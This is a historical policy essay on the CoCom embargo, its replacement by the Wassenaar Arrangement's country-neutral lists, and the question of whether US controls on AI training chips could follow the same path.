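# From CoCom's Embargo to Wassenaar's Country-Neutral Lists, and Whether AI Compute Controls Could Follow

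## How the CoCom embargo worked and why it lost support

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on strategic goods bound for the Soviet bloc and China through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996 with Russia as a founding member, keeps common lists of sensitive goods that name no target country. Controls on compute, meaning the chips and computing power used to train and run AI models, still name countries in 2026. Whether they could also be replaced by risk-based rules that rivals would accept depends a good deal on what CoCom did in practice and why its members gave it up.

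### What an export control consists of

Export controls mostly concern dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. People argue much more about selling these items to a rival than about selling tanks. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a US Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gives jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as examples.

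A government that wants to control such items draws up a control list, which defines them by technical parameters. An exporter of a listed item needs a licence, which is permission for one export or class of exports. Before granting it, officials want to know the end use (what the buyer will do with the item) and the end user (who the buyer is). They may ask the buyer for a signed declaration. They may also run an end-user check, which the National Academies' *Glossary*, part of a 1987 report on US controls, defines as an investigation to confirm that the recipient is reputable and really in the business it claims. Officials also ask about foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls. If the buyer can, refusing the licence loses the exporter a sale but does little to hinder the buyer.

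Actor-based controls depend on who receives or uses an item, whether that is a country, a firm or a firm's parent. A ban on selling precision milling machines to the Soviet Union is one example. Activity-based controls depend on what someone does with the item, regardless of who does it. An example would be a ban on using those machines to cut submarine propellers in any country. Real regimes mix the two. An end-use declaration concerns an activity, but governments have usually decided whether to require one based on the destination country.

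An export control regime can treat countries unequally through its membership, its control list and its licensing. Members decide who may join and which items to control, and they can pick items whose loss hurts one country more than another. Officials then decide who gets a licence, and they can interpret the same text generously for one buyer and strictly for another. A country-neutral rule, one whose text names no target country, removes open discrimination from the list but can leave membership and licensing unchanged.

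CoCom discriminated between countries in its membership, its licensing and its control list. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of COCOM*, calls it a "restricted" institution because no country could earn admission by meeting a published standard of conduct. Licensing depended on a roster of proscribed countries. The control list described machines and materials rather than states, but the criteria for choosing them still discriminated. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, gives three grounds for listing a dual-use item, one of which was that the proscribed nations had a military shortage of it that they were unlikely to overcome.

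### Three lists and a veto

The United States, Britain and France worked out the idea for CoCom in the late 1940s, amid the Berlin crisis, the Communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic bomb. They and four other West European states agreed on the framework in November 1949, and the committee began work on 1 January 1950. It grew to 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality, though some cooperated informally.

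CoCom had no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed and described a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow the group's unanimous decisions. German officials told the Office's researchers that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because governments would then have to defend the embargo openly in their parliaments. The informality also left the embargo open to legal challenge. In 1969 a Tokyo court held that Japan's trade ministry had no legal power to refuse export approval on CoCom grounds for 19 items bound for an industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai. *Japan's Strategic Trade Controls*, a study from about 1990 by the Washington firm Nomos Corporation, reports that the ministry kept applying the CoCom rules anyway and that exporters rarely objected.

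American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods east. The United States never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The first two caused little argument. The industrial list covered dual-use items, and in 1979 it had three levels: goods under embargo, goods that members could sell up to a set quantity, and goods that they could sell freely if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. The embargo section grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 in July 1958 and stood at 149 by 1976. In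 the 1980s the members also marked some listed items for national discretion, which meant that a government could license them without asking the other members, as it had to do for most of the rest.

CoCom's members had to agree unanimously to any change to a list and any exception for a particular sale. Grimmett (2006) writes in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress, that "consensus" gave every member a veto over every other member's exports, and that the United States was the member most likely to use it. In 1977, the committee considered 1,087 exception requests and refused 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American exporters accounted for 419 of the requests that year, none of which was refused.

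CoCom's refusal rate of under three per cent probably makes it look more lenient than it was. Governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee in Paris and settled them at a high political level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. Firms also tend not to apply when they expect to be refused. Members nearly always honoured the veto, but it had no legal force. A member could declare a "national interest exception" and ship anyway, and a State Department official counted about twelve such cases in thirty years.

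### One machine tool, step by step

In the 1980s, a Japanese firm would have needed an exception to CoCom's rules to sell a five-axis milling machine to a turbine works in Poland, because CoCom set a limit of two axes for machines sold to the Soviet bloc. Axes are the independent directions in which a machine can move the tool or the workpiece, and having more of them lets it cut more complicated curves.

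The process begins at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) in Tokyo, with a "pre-examination application" that lists the machine, the end use and the end user. MITI's officials determine whether they can decide alone. In this case they cannot, so if they favour the sale, Japan submits an exception request in Paris and the other governments start their own reviews.

Washington's review took the longest. Under the 1979 procedure, a State Department office passed the request to a working group from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If the group could not agree, the case went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. Reviewers considered the machine's specifications, the stated use, the user, and whether the Poles could buy something comparable elsewhere. CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days, followed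 by a two-week extension and then weekly ones if the requesting country allowed them. The United States missed these deadlines most often, and congressional auditors found that some of its export officials did not know the deadlines existed.

The members might also bargain, asking the firm to substitute a less capable machine or accept conditions on its use. If everyone agreed, MITI would then process the licence application. If one government still objected, the firm could neither apply for a licence nor appeal. If the turbine works had been in Leningrad, the request would have had almost no chance, because after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the members adopted a policy of granting no exceptions for the Soviet Union on items under the general embargo.

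A sale to a Western customer raised a different worry, that the customer would resell the machine to someone else. To prevent this, CoCom used two documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification. If an Austrian company bought a machine from Japan, for example, it would promise the Austrian government not to re-export the machine except under Austrian rules. Austria would certify that promise to Japan before shipment and later confirm that the machine had arrived. These checks worked only where governments took part. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the 1987 report, found that there were only a handful of non-members from which all CoCom members required these documents, and that few members checked how goods were used in the West. It called surveillance of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system.

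### The quarrels over the industrial list

As late as 1987, the panel found that the allies had had no major dispute over the principle of the embargo, though they often disagreed about its scope and means. The scope determined how much trade they lost, and the United States asked for broader controls than its partners at every review. It had by far the largest staff for the work, which the panel thought might explain the number of American proposals. The other members mostly reacted to these proposals, often with their own exporters in mind. One dispute, over which computers to deny the Soviet military, took ten years to settle.

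The unanimity rule made this worse. It reasonably allowed a government to block a new control that it thought pointless, but it also allowed a single member to keep an item on the list when all the others no longer believed in the restriction. The panel complained that those members would then pay the restriction lip service and enforce it laxly. It proposed keeping unanimity for additions but letting less than the full membership remove items.

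A 1976 case shows how strict rules and lax enforcement could put companies that followed the rules at a disadvantage. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, arguing that the presses would help the Soviet aircraft industry, but took the case to CoCom after learning that comparable presses were available from France. According to Wrubel, the French had exported theirs without asking the committee. CoCom rejected the American request because France had never admitted to the sales. Cyril Bath lost the business, although the Soviet Union already had the French presses.

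Europeans, for their part, resented American re-export controls. US law still applied to American goods and technology after they were exported, so a French firm that wanted to resell an item containing enough American parts had to apply to Washington as if it were a US company. No other CoCom member claimed this power. The allies saw it as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and the French suspected that delays in approval gave American competitors a head start. They also found the decisions hard to predict. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of a Sperry-Univac computer to the Soviet news agency Tass for political reasons, then reversed his decision the following April. The contract eventually went to a French firm.

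On visits to European and Asian capitals, the 1987 panel looked for evidence that the United States used the exceptions process to favour its own companies, and found none. This probably did little to ease the allies' suspicions. American executives were just as convinced that French, German and Japanese firms evaded the rules with their governments' connivance, though the Office of Technology Assessment judged the evidence for that to be mostly circumstantial or anecdotal. Suspicions on both sides were hard to disprove because CoCom published neither its lists nor its decisions.

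### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of the embargo began in Moscow around 1980, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, approached a small Japanese trading firm. The firm then approached Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the Toshiba electronics group. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape ship propellers up to 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to control them. A second batch of four five-axis machines followed in 1983.

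A truthful licence application would have gone to CoCom in Paris and been rejected. Toshiba Machine instead told MITI that it was selling a two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were for less sophisticated machinery. Both companies got their licences. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) records that the nine-axis machines were installed at Leningrad's Baltic factory, the first two by December 1983.

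Nobody vetoed the sale because nobody outside Tokyo and Oslo had reason to look at it. CoCom's unanimity rule depended on exporters describing their goods accurately to their national licensing office, and those offices had few staff. Norway had six officials for all its export licensing, by Wrubel's account. MITI had 40 at the start of its 1987 budget year, and Nomos Corporation reports that the ministry largely trusted firms to fill in their forms truthfully. Accounts of how the sale came to light differ. In one, an employee of the trading firm wrote to CoCom after a failed attempt at blackmail. In the other, Pentagon officials pieced it together from several clues.

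When the story broke in 1987, American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the press and debated a ban on Toshiba's products. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the proscribed countries for a year, rewrote its law so that it could restrict exports on security grounds, and raised MITI's licensing staff to 103. The criminal penalties were small. In March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences. It convicted them only over parts and software shipped later, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired.

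The harm the machines did is much less certain than the outrage suggested. One Pentagon official put the cost of catching up with quieter Soviet submarines at $25 to $30 billion, but other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to settle the question. US authorities also contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The case is solid evidence about enforcement but weak evidence of how much harm a single leak does.

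### China on a different setting

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, and restricted exports to China and North Korea more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957. For more than twenty years afterwards, the same controls applied to China and the Soviet Union, even as the two countries fell out.

By 1979 West German officials feared a new differential, this time in China's favour, and thought it might cause CoCom to disintegrate. The differential did come, but CoCom survived it. The United States moved China into a more lenient licensing group in 1983, and in 1985 the committee approved faster handling of exception requests for China. Officials called the relaxation the "Green Line". China remained a proscribed country throughout, which shows how far a regime's licensing can change while its formal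 categories stay the same. The relaxation also set terms that others could ask for, and by 1990 a British electronics trade group was urging its government to extend them to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

### Why the members gave it up

A National Academies panel toured European capitals in the spring of 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. The Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that almost nobody the panel met wanted to abolish export controls, but nobody still believed the Warsaw Pact would invade Western Europe. A French diplomat said Soviet intentions looked less threatening, though Soviet capabilities had not shrunk. Many of the others, especially the Germans, saw potential customers in the East.

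CoCom first responded by cutting its control list. At a meeting in Paris on 6 and 7 June 1990, the members agreed to a British proposal to replace the industrial list with a short "core list", and removed 30 items at once, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990). In 1991 they agreed to halve the remaining controls. This followed a 33 per cent cut the year before, according to the White House statement in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). Together, the two cuts would have left roughly a third of the earlier list.

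The National Academies panel proposed in 1991 that CoCom presume approval rather than denial for exports to a proscribed country wherever it could verify the end use. That would have moved the regime some way from actor-based towards activity-based control. British officials had already told the panel they doubted such schemes. They thought East European guarantees against diversion were nearly worthless, and inspectors would have had to keep checking equipment for its whole life, at a cost nobody had budgeted for.

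In June 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, the members set up a cooperation forum with the reforming states of the former bloc. These countries were on the embargo's target list, but they were now learning to run the same kind of licensing system as CoCom's members. According to a British Foreign Office paper, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), they would build their own export controls, and CoCom would relax its controls on them in return.

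Lipson gives several reasons why the members did not keep CoCom and reform it further, even though NATO survived the loss of its enemy. One was export competition. East-West trade made up 1.7 per cent of American exports in the early 1980s but between 2 and 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger European countries, so the allies had more to lose from the embargo and more to gain from new markets in the east. American firms had complaints too. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that controls cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, although that figure covers the whole American system and not CoCom alone.

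Resentment of American dominance also weakened support for CoCom. That resentment was as old as the committee but had never been enough to break it up. In 1979, long after US aid had stopped giving Washington leverage, the Office of Technology Assessment found that Europeans and Japanese thought CoCom useful. After 1989, with the threat gone, allies had much less reason to put up with the veto and the re-export rules for the sake of a common defence.

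Lipson gives most weight to a change in US aims. The US government now wanted Russia to convert its arms factories to civilian work and develop a market economy, and it had concluded that its own embargo was getting in the way. Russian telecommunications, for example, needed a great deal of Western equipment. CoCom's purpose was to deny such goods to Moscow, so it was poorly suited to supplying them, and its name alone reminded the countries it had targeted of the Cold War.

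Accounts differ on who first pushed to end CoCom. American officials traced the decision to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded it. Either way, the United States, the strictest member, no longer wished to defend CoCom, and no other member was going to. At a high-level meeting in The Hague on 16 November 1993, the members agreed to wind up CoCom and negotiate a successor aimed at limiting the spread of weapons. Until they had one, each government would apply the old controls at its own discretion, and none could veto another's sales.

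## How Wassenaar was negotiated and how its lists work

CoCom's members had planned to open a successor on the day CoCom closed, 31 March 1994. It opened more than two years late, and some people called the gap "NoCom".

The talks on a successor, known as the New Forum, grew out of an American proposal of mid-1993. In *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World* (Davis 1994), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, US Under Secretary of State Lynn Davis gave four aims. The United States wanted a regime that would deal firmly with Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. It also wanted to help Russia and the other former Soviet states build working export controls, to bring conventional arms sales under joint control for the first time, and to stop American exporters losing out because other suppliers coordinated poorly. The 1991 Gulf War motivated much of this. Suppliers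 from East and West, including American firms, had helped Saddam Hussein arm before he invaded Kuwait, as Davis (1996) acknowledged in *The Wassenaar Arrangement*.

The first two aims soon collided, because Russia was selling arms to Iran.

### The dispute over Russia and Iran

At a summit in Moscow in January 1994, Russia said it wanted to join the new regime. That spring, Grimmett writes, State Department officials said they would oppose Russia's entry as long as it sold weapons to Iran. In September, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Promise on Iran Stirs Trouble at Home*, President Yeltsin promised no new contracts or shipments once Russia had fulfilled the existing contracts.

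By Lipson's account, the talks deadlocked over Russia's existing arms contracts with Iran at a meeting on 21 and 22 December 1994 in Wassenaar, a town near The Hague. The contracts covered Kilo-class submarines, T-72 tanks and fighter aircraft. The Americans reportedly wanted to found the regime without Russia, but the Europeans refused because they thought it could not be effective or legitimate unless Russia joined. The Europeans and the Japanese also worried less about Iran, and would have let Russia in first and settled the arms sales later.

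Russia's membership mattered for effectiveness because Russia had many weapons to sell and needed the money, so from outside it could have supplied whatever the members refused to sell. The point about legitimacy probably had more to do with appearances, since CoCom's members and a few neutral countries meeting without Russia would have looked a lot like CoCom.

At another Moscow summit in May 1995, President Clinton announced enough progress on arms sales for Russia to become a founding member, in remarks published by govinfo. On 30 June, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an aide-memoire, a written diplomatic note, setting out the terms. Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish deliveries under existing ones by the end of 1999. In exchange, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States supported Russia as a founding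 member of the new regime.

Senator Joseph Biden quoted further terms of the note at a hearing in October 2000, which appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001). Russia's promise covered arms-related technology as well as weapons. An annex listed the deliveries still to come, and Russia could not rewrite the old contracts to increase those deliveries. The United States was "prepared to take appropriate steps" to spare Russia any penalties under American law for the listed deliveries.

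Senators disagreed about what this bargain had achieved. Gordon Smith, a Republican, objected that Russia had since delivered Iran's third Kilo submarine. Biden, a Democrat, answered that Russia's arms deals with Iran under Clinton came to only a tenth of those under the previous president. Both could be right, because the bargain allowed deliveries under existing contracts but forbade new contracts.

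Russia did not keep to the deadline. The Clinton Library's *Russian American Aide Memoire*, a guide to the archived papers, records that in 1999 Russia told the United States it would go on selling arms to Iran after the end of the year. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright protested in a letter of January 2000, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Agreements over Iran in Spotlight* (2000). But Russia had by then belonged to Wassenaar for more than three years, and the founding text contains no procedure for expelling a member, so Washington had already given up its best means of pressure by letting Russia in.

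China got no such bargain. The chairman of the New Forum, the Dutch official Frans Engering, had a mandate in 1994 to open talks with Beijing, and Lipson notes that Japan hoped China would be a founding member. The United States did not expect it to be. Clinton administration officials said China had not been invited because it exported weapons to Iran and Pakistan and had other shortcomings. Russia had been arming Iran too, but the Europeans would not start without Russia, and no government seems to have insisted on including China in the same way.

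### The plenary that failed

Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, and 28 states agreed on 19 December to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement. They still had to settle some of the rules. When 31 states met in Vienna on 2 and 3 April 1996 for what they intended as the first plenary, they quarrelled over undercuts, in which one member sells an item that another has refused to sell to the same buyer.

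All the delegations accepted that members should report undercuts, but they could not agree when. The Russians wanted to report after completing the sale. The others wanted a report when a government issued the licence, normally before the goods left, so that the member that had refused the sale would have some chance to object before the buyer had the goods. The United States would not set up the secretariat until Russia gave way. "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization," one delegate said.

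Reports of refusals raised a related worry, because every other supplier could learn from them that a particular buyer wanted something and had failed to get it. According to one press report that Lipson cites, Moscow insisted on using other countries' notices as leads for its own sales. Any regime that shares refusals among competing exporters runs this risk and can rely only on its members' restraint to contain it.

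The delegates suspended the meeting and returned on 11 July, afraid that another failure would end the project. Engering had stepped aside in frustration, and Staffan Sohlman of the Swedish foreign ministry replaced him. This time the Russians accepted the April text. Bulgaria and Ukraine joined, which brought the number of founders to 33, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own chronology. The Americans and Germans were still arguing at the end of the year about whose candidate should run the secretariat.

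The new lists were due to take effect on 1 November 1996. The British government told Parliament that they were shorter than the earlier ones, "thus benefiting British industry" (Hansard 1996). It also described the arrangement as a political commitment rather than a legal one. Only half the members submitted data on dual-use exports in a voluntary exchange in September 1996, although Lipson reports much better participation the following March.

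### What the members agreed to

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements*, is a few pages long, plus appendices. Its first clause commits members to greater openness and responsibility in arms and dual-use exports, to prevent "destabilising accumulations". The concern is that any country might build up enough weapons to upset its region, whereas CoCom was meant to stop a particular bloc from growing stronger.

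The members did not define "destabilising" in the text. In 1998 they agreed on a non-binding set of questions to help them judge, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reproduces. The questions cover, for example, a state's military doctrine and whether it wants the weapons for defence, prestige or a strategic advantage. To answer them, officials have to form a view of particular countries, even though the rule names none.

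Under its best-known clause, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". The clause just before it allows something close to targeting, since members will cooperate to keep arms and sensitive dual-use items from military users if "the behaviour of a state is, or becomes, a cause for serious concern". Together, the clauses mean that no country is a permanent target, but any country can become one if the members judge its conduct to be a serious concern.

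Members also promised not to impede "bona fide civil transactions" or interfere with any state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. They left each government to decide which transactions are genuinely civil. This suited the Europeans, because the dispute over their high-technology sales to Iran was mostly about whether those sales were civil. Davis admitted in 1996 that the United States still had serious concerns about the sales. She claimed only a growing recognition that some of this trade should not be secret, even when the goods were for civilian use.

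Membership is open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that meet certain criteria. An applicant should produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow the main treaties and supplier agreements against the spread of weapons, and have fully effective export controls. Lipson therefore classes Wassenaar as "conditionally open", in contrast to CoCom. The text describes these criteria as factors for the members to consider, and every existing member must agree to an admission, so a state can meet all the criteria and still not be admitted. Wassenaar had 42 members at the latest count, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. India is a member, but China is not.

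One footnote weakens the duty to control everything on the lists. In it, France and Russia recorded that they viewed the dual-use list as a "reference list", an aid to choosing which goods to control. France later withdrew its name, and the 2015 text names Russia and Ukraine.

### The four countries that the text leaves out

The United States wanted Wassenaar to target Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea by name. Most other governments preferred a general aim of security and stability, with each member choosing its own targets. In the April 1996 talks, France and Germany resisted naming any country.

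Washington got much of what it wanted through national policies and bilateral agreements instead. Davis said in January 1996 that every participating country had a national policy against transferring arms, or sensitive technology for military purposes, to those four states. The United States had insisted on this as a condition of membership and would insist on it for newcomers. The published criteria mention only "appropriate national policies", which is probably a vague reference to this understanding. The United States also had bilateral agreements on Iran with Russia and other prospective members, and Davis said that American intelligence would help to check that governments kept them.

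The understanding mattered most for Iran and North Korea, since Iraq and Libya were already under UN sanctions. It was also narrower than a CoCom embargo. It covered arms and military uses but did not settle the dispute between Washington and the Europeans over civilian sales to Iran.

Country-neutral wording had one practical advantage for the United States. American negotiators had asked members to exchange information focused on unstable regions. Others objected that this would mean "targeting" particular countries, so the members agreed to share information on exports worldwide instead. Davis conceded the defeat but pointed out that the United States would receive everything it had asked for and more.

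Both sides could sign because they settled the wording and the targets separately. France, Germany and Russia got a text that named no countries, and the United States got assurances about the countries it cared about most. A country-neutral agreement on compute might need similar side assurances, which would be hard to arrange if the country at issue were meant to join.

### How an item gets onto a list

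Wassenaar has a Munitions List for arms and a Dual-Use List. The Dual-Use List contains a Sensitive List, which in turn contains a Very Sensitive List. Members initially classed more than a hundred items as sensitive, including machine tools, computers and telecommunications equipment. The Very Sensitive List includes materials for stealth technology and equipment for detecting submarines.

Negotiators agreed on the first criteria for listing dual-use items in 1994, two years before the regime began. The later version, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), requires an item to be a major or key element in the "indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities", which means roughly that it would help a country make or improve its own weapons. Members then consider whether the item is available from countries outside the arrangement, whether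 governments can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it.

The shorter lists have stricter criteria. A sensitive item must relate directly to advanced conventional weapons, and members should leave out materials and components in general commercial use. A very sensitive item must be essential to the most advanced weapons.

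One of CoCom's criteria was whether the proscribed countries were short of an item. None of the Wassenaar criteria refers to a country in this way, but the foreign availability test still distinguishes members from non-members. A Chinese firm's ability to supply a comparable machine counts against listing it, whereas a Russian firm's does not, because Russia is a member and has agreed to control the machine as well.

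List entries are full of technical detail because they must specify items clearly. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, gives the example of a type of infrared detector identified partly by its response to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. An exporter can check a product against such an entry without guessing at anyone's intentions. But members must keep updating the numbers as technology improves, and a very precise entry can come close to being a published blueprint.

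Evans also argues that no list is objective, however technical it looks, because experts from each government bargain over the wording with their own country's security and exporters in mind. This seems right, and it limits what country-neutral wording can achieve. A threshold that mentions no country can still fall between what two members' firms sell, so that it controls one country's products but not the other's.

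Members negotiate changes to the lists in an Expert Group, which usually holds two formal sessions a year, in spring and in September, each lasting about two weeks. It also holds an informal session in the summer. The annual plenary then adopts the changes, and each government puts them into its own law at its own pace. The current *Control Lists* include changes that members agreed in December 2025.

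Every change to the lists needs consensus, so a single member can block it, as Russia has repeatedly done since 2022. CoCom's members could veto both changes to the lists and each other's sales. Wassenaar's founders kept only the veto over the lists, which gave Russia, a former target of the embargo, a say in what everyone else agreed to control.

### What happens when a firm wants to sell

If a Japanese firm wants to sell a machine tool on the Sensitive List to a factory in a country outside Wassenaar, the Japanese government alone decides whether to grant the licence. This is the principle of national discretion, and the Initial Elements call the decision the "sole responsibility" of each state.

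Japan refuses on 1 March. It should tell the other members within 30 days and must do so within 60, by 30 April. Its notice would normally describe the machine, name the factory and any agents, and give the stated use and the reason for the refusal.

The factory then turns to an Italian firm. Italian officials can read the Japanese notice, but it does not bind them, and they approve the sale on 1 September. Because another member has refused an essentially identical transaction within the past three years, Italy must notify all the other members, again preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, which gives it until 31 October. The rule does not require Italy to hold the machine back until then, and the Japanese government can only complain through diplomatic channels.

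The Russians lost the argument in 1996 over when to report an undercut, and the 60-day reporting period starts when a government approves the licence. For a quick sale, however, the 60 days still give them much of what they wanted. Lipson makes the same point more generally, arguing that the rule works only if it leads to real consultation before the sale, not just notification.

The duties are lighter still for an item that is only on the basic Dual-Use List. Japan would include its refusal in a total it reports twice a year, giving the destination country but not necessarily the buyer. Italy would not have to report undercutting that refusal, because the notice rule covers only items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists.

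Twice a year, members also report totals for the sensitive items they do sell. They promise "extreme vigilance" over very sensitive items, though each applies its own conditions. In 2000 they agreed on a non-binding list of good practices, such as examining each licence separately and getting the buyer to promise not to re-export the item without permission. They also report deliveries of major weapons every six months, including the recipient and the quantity.

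In 2003 the members added a rule for dual-use items that are on no list. If the destination is under a UN arms embargo, or a regional one that the exporting state observes, the government must require a licence once it has told the exporter that the item may be for military use. The rule combines an actor-based test (the embargoed destination) with an activity-based one (the military use). Members did not have to name any country in the rule, because the body that imposed the embargo had already chosen the target.

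The main differences from CoCom come down to who can join, what goes on the list and who decides on a sale.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A closed Western group of 17, with no published standard for entry | Open in principle to exporting states that meet set criteria, if every member agrees; 33 founders |
| List | Secret, with some items chosen for what the target countries lacked; changes needed unanimity | Public, with criteria that name no country; changes need consensus |
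| Licence | Other members could veto most sales of embargoed goods to the target countries | Each government decides alone and reports certain refusals, sales and undercuts |

These reporting rules cover only exports to non-members. Members must still control exports of listed items to all destinations, and Davis stressed that there would be no licence-free trade inside the group, but members need not report refusing an export to another member. The Initial Elements also do not limit what a member may build, buy or do with listed items at home, so Russia could join without accepting any restriction on its own army or industry. Governments would have to accept more under a limit on the size of AI training runs, because it would restrict what their countries' own laboratories may do.

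### Power, economic interest or norms

Lipson finds it puzzling that CoCom's members replaced it at all, and that they made the replacement so large. Agreement usually gets harder as membership grows, and Wassenaar began with almost twice as many members as CoCom had at the end. He applies three theories of international relations to the case and finds that each explains part of it.

Realists explain cooperation by power: states work together against a common threat or because a dominant state makes them. This explains CoCom and its collapse well but Wassenaar poorly. Wassenaar's members could not agree on what the threat was, and the supposedly dominant United States failed to get advance notice of sales or a list of named targets.

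One strand of realism offers a better explanation. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that weaker states help to write an institution's rules so that stronger partners cannot dominate them, and the lack of a veto over sales looks like an example of their success. Lipson doubts this explanation because he thinks the United States of the 1990s had too little power over its richer allies for them to need such protection. He may be dismissing it too quickly, since the allies had lived with an American veto for over forty years and had good reason to rule out its return, whatever Washington could still threaten. In testimony that supports this view, a senior State Department adviser told senators that the United States could not regain the veto because "our allies simply would not agree to it" (Holum 2000).

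Neoliberals look at bargaining between states whose interests partly overlap. Economic interests mattered in the Wassenaar negotiations. New members hoped for better access to Western technology, and European business associations gave their views to the negotiators. Neoliberals also distinguish collaboration problems from coordination problems. In a collaboration problem, all the states gain if all show restraint, but each does better by cheating, so they need monitoring and penalties. In a coordination problem, they only have to agree on a common policy, and after that nobody gains by leaving it. Lipson writes that the Americans saw Wassenaar as an answer to a collaboration problem, while the Europeans saw it as an answer to a coordination problem.

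He objects that the theory cannot predict which problem states will think they face. That is a fair criticism of it as an explanation, but it describes the quarrel over undercuts very well. The Americans seem to have had the stronger argument. A supplier that waits for others to refuse an order and then takes it gains from leaving the common policy, which should not happen in a pure coordination problem.

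Constructivists hold that states act on shared ideas about proper conduct and their own identity. Lipson thinks this explains the most about Wassenaar, including its open membership, its refusal to single out countries, and Russia's wish to belong. In the early 1990s Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, wanted his country to join what he saw as the "civilised" community of states, and export controls were part of belonging to it.

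The theory fits the wording of the Initial Elements better than it fits the bargaining. Russia's entry required a written deal over submarines and tanks, and its delegates then nearly caused the founding plenary to fail over a rule that might have reduced its sales. Neutral wording also served commercial interests, because it let governments join without offending their customers. Norms probably explain why the regime was open and named no target countries, but the members' interests as exporters better explain why its rules on sales were so weak.

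Lipson also concluded from the theory that it might be worth admitting countries with imperfect export controls, in the expectation that they would improve their practices as members. He cited others who wanted to engage China early for similar reasons. Russia's conduct in 1999, the year he published, gave this hope little support. Russia announced that it would keep selling arms to Iran, and at the December plenary Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked an American proposal to ban undercuts altogether.

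## How AI compute is controlled in 2026

The main controls on AI compute in 2026 are American rules issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), not entries on a Wassenaar list. The US government can tighten or drop them without asking any other government, and has done both several times since 2022. The rules also apply outside the United States, to American chips after export and to many foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Europeans resented the same kind of American control over goods outside the United States while CoCom existed.

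### Why governments can control chips

A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Chips are easier to control, partly because few companies can make them. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of these and depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A government with influence over these firms can restrict supply almost everywhere. The United States has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

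Chips are also physical goods that have to cross borders, and training a large model takes a great many of them. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. The chips alone would draw more than 20 megawatts. Such a site would be hard to hide, although a single server fits in a crate.

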